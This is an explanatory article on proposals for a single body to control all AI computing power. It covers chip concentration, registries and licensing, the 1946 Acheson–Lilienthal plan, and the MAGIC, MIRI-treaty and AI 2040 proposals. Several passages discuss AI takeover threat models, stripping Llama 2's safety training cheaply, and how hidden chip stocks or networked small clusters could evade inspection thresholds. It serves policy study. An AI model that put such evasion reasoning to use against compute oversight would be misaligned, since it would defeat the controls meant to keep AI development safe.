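# Central control of all AI computing power by a single governing body: feasibility, obstacles and opposition

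## What central control of all compute would mean

Under central control of all compute, a single body would decide who may use the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), how much each user gets, and for what purpose. In AI governance, "compute" means both this computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Central control is the extreme case of compute governance, which covers every attempt to steer AI through hardware, from counting chips to restricting their export. No government or international body has tried it. Writers on compute governance who mention the idea at all tend to dismiss it in the same sentence, because it would be very hard to carry out and many people would oppose it.

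Four features set the proposal apart from milder schemes. It covers all compute, not just one country's or company's share. A single body makes the decisions. That body allocates compute, deciding how much each user gets, rather than only keeping records or sending inspectors. It also follows a policy that the parties have agreed, so a state that seized the world's chips and distributed them as it pleased would not qualify. Who the parties are (governments, companies, some kind of world assembly) remains an open question.

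The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation, was very ambitious but still fell short of central control of all compute. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, describes it as an attempt to keep American leadership through global control of compute. The rule sorted countries into three tiers with different restrictions. As an export rule, it did not cover chips that American companies kept in the US, and the US government wrote it alone. The government withdrew it in May 2025.

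### Chips, training and inference

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the methods a system uses to learn from the data) and compute. The most capable systems get their compute from AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors, different from the chips in phones and laptops. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

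Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running huge quantities of data through it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They assume that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice. On those numbers, training GPT-4 would take about 2,100 years on a single H100 and 39 days on a cluster of 20,000.

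Inference is the running of a finished model. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs a great many copies. OpenAI serves around a billion people and in 2025 divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI. An authority that controlled all compute would therefore decide whether existing AI services could keep running, and for whom, as well as whether new models could be built.

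### Why control would run through the chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and very few companies make it.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. All the world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Buildings with enough power for a large cluster are hard to hide from satellites, though an owner could put one underground at extra cost. However, satellite images do not show what runs inside, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines.

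A chip is excludable because whoever physically holds it can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The cloud companies therefore already have this power over them. Nobody has the same power over an algorithm, because it is very difficult to take a method back once people have a copy. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

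Chips are also easy to count, at least in principle. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's performance with that of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets the standard at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Outsiders' estimates for individual users are much rougher, ranging from about 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can train.

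The supply chain is concentrated largely in three companies, which makes all of this easier. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips, though its share depends on which chips are counted. Sastry and colleagues put it at over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells). Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and its figures give Nvidia 65.5 per cent of the AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Google about 22 per cent. Nvidia is the only one of the three companies with serious competitors.

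TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. It held a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes many older and simpler chips. BlueDot Impact puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at around 90 per cent.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that builds the machines for printing circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*). ASML plans to build at least 60 of the standard model in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing* (2026). Inspectors could plausibly track each of 60 bus-sized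 machines a year, but not every chip made with them.

How long the concentration lasts depends a good deal on China. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a Shanghai group has begun mass production of the previous generation of lithography machines. China also has a prototype EUV machine that has generated the right kind of light but no commercially viable chips, and officials hope for working chips between 2028 and 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?*. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (October 2026) still placed China well behind. So for now, a handful of governments can decide which countries receive advanced chips, with or without a world body.

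### The steps from a registry to ownership

Several policies fall between leaving compute alone and owning all of it. The mildest is a chip registry, a record of AI chips, their owners and their locations. Chipmakers and resellers would report every transfer, preferably using an identifier built into the chip at the factory. The registry's operator would then know who holds which chips and could find out who was responsible for one that goes missing. The registry would not cover how the chips are used.

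Reporting requirements fill that gap, but they rely on what compute users disclose about themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must report safety-test results and any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required companies to give notice of planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such reports give officials early warning, but they also contain a lot of commercially sensitive information that spies would want.

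Monitoring how companies use their chips lets inspectors check whether the companies' reports are true, but does not by itself let them forbid any use. Inspectors might read secure activity logs kept by the chips, or infer the use from a cluster's data traffic. A cluster that serves customers exchanges data with the internet all day, while one that is training a model mostly reads data from local storage.

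A regulator could refuse access to computing power by withholding licenses to own AI chips or to begin large training runs. Sastry and colleagues describe building licensing into the hardware, with each chip carrying a digital certificate that the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops. The chipmaker would administer the certificates, so Nvidia and its competitors would hold part of the power. Sastry and colleagues call such technical enforcement "highly speculative" and present it as a direction for research.

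A cap applies to everyone. It could limit the size of any one training run, or the number of AI chips that factories may produce in a year, and whoever sets it gains influence over the pace of the whole field. However, they do not choose which users get computing power. Under a production quota, for example, chip prices would probably rise and the poorest buyers would drop out.

Central control in the full sense begins with allocation, when officials decide who gets computing power. Governments already do this on a small scale. The United States, for example, gives researchers access to publicly funded computing through the National AI Research Resource. If one office allocated all compute, every company, university, ministry and army would have to apply to it. The office would have to compare a hospital's request with a weapons laboratory's, and a chatbot with a climate model.

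Ownership goes further than allocation, mainly by making enforcement easier. An owner can decline to hand over chips, whereas an authority that only allocates them has to find disobedient users and stop them. The closest detailed idea is the compute reserve in Sastry and colleagues' survey, in which one government or a group of them would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then lease or resell them at whatever pace seemed safe. Chips already in use would stay with their present owners, so for the first several years the reserve would fall far short of controlling all compute. The buyers would also lose money as newer chips made their stock obsolete.

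### What counts as "all" compute

Much of the disagreement about feasibility comes from the word "all", which literally covers every processor, including those in phones, cars and washing machines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 per cent of the high-end ones. A body that controlled everything would have to police hundreds of thousands of irrelevant chips for each relevant one. Many of those irrelevant chips are in people's homes, and their supply chain is far less concentrated than that of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues reject controls that broad.

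At the other extreme, "all compute" could mean every large cluster. The 2023 US executive order defined a large cluster as a single data centre with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at the chip's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The number of sites on that scale is manageable. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of around 140 data centres of roughly 100 megawatts or more in 2023, not all of them for AI. There must be more today, since OpenAI's own power use rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, but a staff of ordinary size could still visit them all.

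A body that controlled only clusters would leave a lot of AI work outside its control. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. A developer might also spread a training run across many smaller sites, if the methods improve.

The remaining option is to control every AI chip, including those outside large clusters. This fits the proposal best, since it covers the hardware that matters for AI and leaves out the processors in household appliances. It is also much harder than watching clusters, because the authority must account for millions of chips that a person can carry. The definition of an AI chip is not firm either. US export controls have exempted gaming chips, yet many gaming chips can be linked together to train a model, with some loss of performance. The authority would have to keep revising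 which chips it covers, and each revision would bring in more owners who had not expected to come under its control.

### Where opinions divide

There are roughly four positions on how far control of compute should go. The first is that a single authority should control AI hardware. The second is that the United States and China should supervise it jointly, with each able to check on the other. The third is that regulation should cover only the largest clusters and the most dangerous uses. The fourth is that central power over compute is itself the danger, whoever holds it and whatever the policy is.

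Five questions divide them:

- Could anyone find all the chips and keep track of them?
- For how long would control of the chips amount to control of AI, when better algorithms get the same results from less compute every year?
- Could one body allocate compute well?
- Would governments accept it?
- Would the companies that own the chips accept it, and would the public?

The same fact can support both sides of the debate over central control. Reliable tracking of chips, for example, would make a single authority more practical but also less necessary, because rival governments that can count each other's chips have less need for a body above them to do it.

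## The case for one authority over AI hardware

Supporters of a single authority answer that counting a rival's chips is not enough. A government can know exactly how many AI chips another country has and still not know what that country will do with them next month. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- One sufficiently dangerous AI project, anywhere in the world, threatens everyone.
- Rival governments and companies cannot trust each other to hold back.
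- Inspections do not fix this. A country that passes every inspection still has its facilities, and can "break out" of the agreement by putting them to a forbidden use.
- Therefore the dangerous capacity should belong to everyone in common, under one body.

The conclusion also needs a premise that often goes unstated, which is that the common body would be safer than the rivals it replaces.

### Danger and distrust

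The danger comes mainly from superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, so the evidence is expert opinion. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites survey results in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

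AI could be a threat even if it stays under human control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought admits this is speculative, but it gives people who are not worried about rogue AI a reason to fear a rival's project. Someone who thinks both outcomes are extremely unlikely can reject the argument here, but for everyone else, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify some drastic policies.

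The claim about distrust has better evidence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly running a bioweapons programme of about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence underestimated its size tenfold until defectors came forward. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* uses both cases to argue against AI treaties that rely on inspection. But they also count against common ownership, because a government that cheats on a limit could also secretly keep some of the chips it promised to hand over. Supporters have to explain why cheating would be harder under a common owner.

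The premises so far support any strict treaty, including a ban with inspectors. The case for common ownership also depends on the claim that inspection fails, and the fullest argument for that claim was made eighty years ago.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, and three industrial executives. They finished their report, still known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in under eight weeks.

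Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to enforce the ban offered "no prospect of security". They had started with this plan, which was popular at the time. The main problem was that making nuclear fuel for power and making it for bombs involve mostly the same steps. A country could legally mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, and the inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the product.

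The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not find a factory that used a principle they did not know. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone so capable would want a job policing and auditing. They cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. The inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Every inquiry would challenge the host country's good faith in front of its own citizens. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

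Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium, and do the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence, including running research reactors, making medical isotopes and operating power stations with fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. If atomic power became widespread, these licensed plants might supply about half of it.

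The best part of the report explains why cheating would be harder. An inspection treaty allows national uranium mines, so other countries can only guess what a mine is for. Under common ownership, any mine that the authority does not run is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". The authority's own engineers, who would know the technology from running the plants, could do most of the remaining inspection during their ordinary work.

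Under common ownership, a country could still seize the nuclear plants on its territory and build bombs. The authority could never defend a plant against the host country's army, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes any United Nations guard as little more than a token. Instead, the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the major powers, so that a country that seized its share would gain no advantage over the rest. The report estimates that such a country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond.

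The authority was never created because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a revised version of the scheme. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the idea for AI in 2024.

### How far the reasoning carries over to AI

Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap, if anything, more for AI chips than for uranium. The same cluster can serve a chatbot one day and start training a forbidden model the next, which makes inspection harder. In their 1946 plan, Barnard and colleagues could leave much of atomic energy in private hands because they could separate the dangerous stages from the safe ones. But both kinds of AI work run on the same hardware, so a common owner would have to take nearly all AI chips or supervise how everyone uses them.

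The 1946 verdict on inspection now looks too pessimistic. Baker (2023) reviewed the later record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that a treaty on compute-intensive AI would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled successfully. This assumes some preparation, such as finding a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker calls the outlook "qualified optimism", and notes that states were slow to adopt stronger nuclear inspections and that some never did. Even with good inspection, governments would still need enough time to respond after learning that a rival had broken the agreement.

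AI differs most from atomic energy in how soon a country could use what it seized. Barnard and colleagues expected a year or more to pass between seizure and a useful atomic arsenal, whereas a large cluster could repeat GPT-4's training run in weeks. If a seized data centre already held finished models, the country could run them the same day. Spreading the chips around the world would give little protection if the first country to act could win in weeks.

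*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes to deal with this through remote off-switches and built-in means of destroying the largest clusters. If these worked reliably, they would make common ownership much safer, but rival governments could equally well keep their own chips and control the off-switches on each other's.

A better reply in defence of the proposal is that dangerous competition could continue even if inspection worked perfectly and every major power had equally capable AI. Each power could still get ahead by handing more of its economy and armed forces to AI than the others do, with fewer humans to slow it down, and inspectors would find no violation. On this view, the rivalry itself is the problem, as it was for Barnard and colleagues, and only shared control of how AI is used would end it. This is a prediction about machines that do not exist yet, but it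 is the only argument here that covers inference as well as training, so it comes close to justifying control of all compute.

The remaining premise is that a common body would be safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives one reason, which is that competing companies that merged into a single project could spend more of their effort on safety without losing a race. It also warns that the project might become powerful compared with any of its member states. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that a careless or insecure project under one government could do more harm to national security than the status quo. Nobody has run an international project of this kind, so the premise is untested.

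The danger and the distrust are plausible, but they would equally justify a ban enforced by inspection. The argument for common ownership therefore depends on its two weakest premises, that inspection gives too little warning and that the single owner can be trusted.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) was an early proposal that applied the idea to AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues think auditing a model after training is too late, because it could become dangerous during training. They think someone has to watch the whole process and be able to stop it, which requires a single facility and a ban on advanced AI development by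 everyone else.

The ban would be a moratorium on training runs above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. That is about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, so companies could not have trained another model of that size. Member countries would order cloud providers to refuse larger runs and check that other members did the same. Later they would add a directory of chips, and export controls on countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The threshold would fall as algorithms improved. Development of narrow systems, for tasks like medical imaging and fraud detection, could continue as before.

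Inside the facility, researchers would first try to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. They would then increase those abilities slowly, and stop if they could no longer prove the designs safe. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they broke their confidentiality agreements.

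Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a big organisation can keep a secret. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the same history that key ideas would leak even with the security of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, the consortium could not rely on secrecy for long and would have to keep chips away from everyone who had learned its methods.

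Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy. They might later share the profits from general-purpose systems. Any country could join, but access to the most advanced research would be restricted because wide access conflicts with security. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

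The proposal barely addresses allocation. It would give the consortium a monopoly on training the largest models but leave compute used below the threshold with its current owners, which falls short of central control of all compute. A footnote mentions a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while the operators monitored them, but it does not specify who would qualify, how much compute they could have, what they would pay, or who would choose between applicants. The proposal also has no formula for sharing the benefits and no voting rule.

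The 1946 consultants developed this point further. Their scheme would place the dangerous plants wherever they best preserved the balance of power, while countries might bid for the safer power stations. Countries with little coal, oil or water power would have reason to bid the most.

### Later versions

Andrea Miotti, one of the three who proposed the consortium, has since moved towards prohibition. He helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI systems above a set level of compute. *A Narrow Path*, another plan he worked on, begins with measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then adds international institutions. One of these institutions, GUARD, still resembles the consortium, and a reader on the forum LessWrong compared *A Narrow Path* to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

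In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti called an international prohibition on superintelligence "the only solution" and did not mention a joint laboratory. A prohibition provides the same clear warning sign as common ownership, since any attempt to build the forbidden system is a violation whatever its purpose. It also does not require trusting a powerful new institution. Barnard and colleagues had rejected a total ban on atomic energy because it would lose the benefits and leave inspectors ignorant of the technology. Those objections are weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave most of AI legal.

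Others have kept the joint project but reduced its membership. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership between companies and governments allied with the United States. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers would join it, making a formal ban on their work unnecessary.

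Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also concentrates on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, despite worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Its companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, lists advantages over a purely American project, including that it would limit the power of any one country and seem more legitimate. These smaller projects are easier to imagine, but they give up the main benefit of common ownership, because a project without China combines several Western competitors into one and leaves the rivalry between the United States and China in place.

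By contrast, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* comes closest to full central control. Its International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the compute for advanced AI, for both training and inference, in a few secure sites. To stop the organisation from abusing its position, a minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the chips off. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

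### Fair access

Some supporters also want to widen access to compute, a motive that has less to do with catastrophe. Most countries, universities and public-interest researchers cannot afford a large share of the world's AI chips, and a common body could give them compute they could never buy. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes adjustable quotas based on population and need instead of each country's current position in AI. This would redistribute a great deal of compute. A quota based on population alone, for example, would give the United States about 4 per cent of the total, in line with its share of the world's people.

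*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that access is not enough without a say in the rules, and warns that hardware controls could leave the Global South with a system that it "can use but cannot govern". It also envisages "governed compute pools", which countries could lose access to if they seriously or repeatedly broke the rules. Shared compute would then give poorer countries a reason to join and follow the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly treat sharing benefits as a way to attract members who would otherwise have no influence over AI.

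Fair access alone does not require a monopoly, though. A group of governments could buy chips and lend them from a shared pool to poorer countries and researchers, while everyone else kept buying their own. Control of the whole supply would help mainly if chips were so scarce that richer buyers regularly outbid these governments, and a larger budget might solve that too.

The two motives also conflict, because people concerned with safety want fewer people to have access to dangerous amounts of compute, while people concerned with fairness want more people to have access to compute in general. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* tries to meet both aims by letting countries run approved models on monitored chips. A poor country would get far more computing power than it has now, but the central organisation would develop the models and monitor what the country did with them.

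## Joint supervision by the United States and China

The two most detailed plans for controlling AI hardware would have the United States and China supervise the world's AI chips together, on the assumption that each would cheat if it could. Companies would continue to own their chips, while inspectors from both countries would check where the chips are and what they are running. Neither plan gives anyone the job of dividing compute among users, so both stop short of central control, though parts of both come close.

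The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would use joint supervision to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts and then pause its progress for five years.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty is built around the US and China because a halt that left out either country would not last. The team estimates that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next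 competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the US and China, it could admit other powerful states later, and it would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the chip register, monitor factories and propose changes to the rules. The Council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for four years, and either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Other countries could sign the agreement, and the Council might invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote.

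The vetoes protect each government from the other, but they also make the rules hard to tighten. The compute thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improved. In an emergency the Director-General could lower them at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. A government whose companies were doing well under the old threshold could therefore restore it by withholding approval.

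### What the draft would require and forbid

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member country would have to find all its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place them in monitored facilities. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. The country would then give the Technical Body a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

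Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

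The rules for training depend on how much compute a run uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first disclose the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

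A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The MIRI team estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so nobody could stop people from using them, but improving them much would take a lot of chips. The Technical Body could allow activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology, to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

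The draft comes closest to central control in the middle band. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a modest language model would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. But the inspectors would judge only whether the run was safe, not whether the university should get the chips instead of a hospital.

Unauthorised development that broke the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer claimed. Inspectors would therefore have the same clear warning sign as under common ownership.

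### What someone could do with 16 chips

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents has to work together with the thresholds, because chips outside monitored facilities could train a model without anyone knowing. Suppose that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed they pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and reach 10²⁴ in about five years. The MIRI team gets 7.3 days and two years because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100. On either estimate, a small group could secretly do training that requires approval, but a run at the prohibited level would take a large part of the chips' useful life.

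The 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. A determined cheat with about $50 million could buy a hundred such clusters, which would cut the five years back to 18 days if they worked together over ordinary internet connections as well as they would in one building. The draft forbids owners to network small clusters in this way and restricts research into training methods that would make it practical.

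### Research, breaches and conceded costs

The Technical Body would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they are still allowed. It would classify some research as controlled and some as banned. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could keep track of it through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

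A body that controlled all compute would not have this kind of power unless its members granted it. In this respect, the MIRI draft is more intrusive than full central control, even though it leaves the hardware privately owned.

In monitored facilities, the Technical Body can pause a training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and inspectors can have chips powered off if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. If a country broke the agreement or developed dangerous AI outside it, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means, which could include sabotage or military force. The draft also offers a peaceful incentive to join, since members could buy AI chips and non-members generally could not.

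The Council still could not outvote the US or China. If one of them cheated, the other would have to find out and respond largely by itself, so the treaty's force against either country would depend on the other's power. The MIRI team accepts this. Under its proposal, the two governments would run parallel efforts to verify and enforce the agreement, and the Technical Body would help them watch each other by coordinating the inspections.

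The MIRI team concedes several drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, and the US would lose its lead. Inspections might leak military and commercial secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money. A government could also abuse the powers to monitor training and track researchers, although the team thinks an unregulated race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

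It also admits that there is no political will for the agreement yet. Governments would therefore start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the restrictions over time. They could also collect the chips in stages. For example, clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to enter monitored facilities within the first 10 days, and clusters of more than 10,000 within the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity but also give countries more time to hide chips.

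### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends letting AI advance under supervision, although it treats a pause of several decades as a serious alternative. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI, and the group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies race to superintelligence. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. In it, the US and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this policy "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to a column by Timewell, the scenario came out on 9 July 2026, and its authors were still revising it in late September.

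Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives the clearest short account of how it would work. Scott Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but is not one of its official authors. The agreement has three parts:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that make them, to deliver only to licensed customers. Both countries send auditors to the factories.
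2. They find the chips that already exist. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest.
3. They put all these chips in licensed data centres, known as "whitesites", where auditors from the other country can check what the chips are doing.

Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still train models and sell access to them. There would be a limit on how capable the models could be, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world would have access to the results. Other countries would follow the rules with little say in them, in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

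MIRI would limit the compute used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Plan A would limit capability itself, which is closer to what people are worried about but requires the regulators to measure capability well and agree on the result.

Plan A also takes the opposite approach to research, having companies make it public instead of restricting who may do it. Neither government could then gain much from a secret discovery in the other's laboratories, and companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors could copy. Co-author Romeo Dean has since accepted in an interview that openness would not slow research enough, and that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

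### The hidden 1.5 per cent

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates in its supplement on covert projects that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 per cent is 225,000, and the world's stock would be much larger by the time of an agreement. On the assumptions used above for 16 chips, 225,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

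The MIRI draft could not tolerate a hidden stock of that size, but Plan A is designed to. A secret program under Plan A has to overtake legal models that keep improving on far more compute, whereas under MIRI's rules it only has to beat legal models that stay roughly as capable as they are now. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a country which had hidden 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

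That decade sets a deadline for the rest of the plan. In its timetable, the two countries make their agreement in 2029. In the early 2030s they let the companies train more capable models as fast as seems safe. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and put huge numbers of copies to work, especially on making AI safe. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, they hand some powers to AI systems they trust, including control of nuclear weapons, and allow development to continue towards superintelligence.

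In the meantime, supervision would extend beyond data centres. Alexander describes an economy that more than doubles in some years, and this growth could itself set off an arms race. The two countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. A central authority over compute would need little, if any, more influence over the economy than this arrangement involves.

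If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists this "mutually assured compute destruction" among the parts of the plan people are most likely to remember. To make the threat credible, the scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power can easily reach them. This arrangement resembles the 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants around the world, but its aim is to let each side destroy the other's facilities quickly.

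### Criticism of the bargain

Much of the criticism concerns the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Friedman thinks these admissions are honest but damaging, because a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

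He mainly argues that Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which is why China might sign and why Washington might refuse. If an agreement preserved the American lead instead, Washington might sign and China might refuse. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to accept the rule, or to keep accepting it as the balance of power changes.

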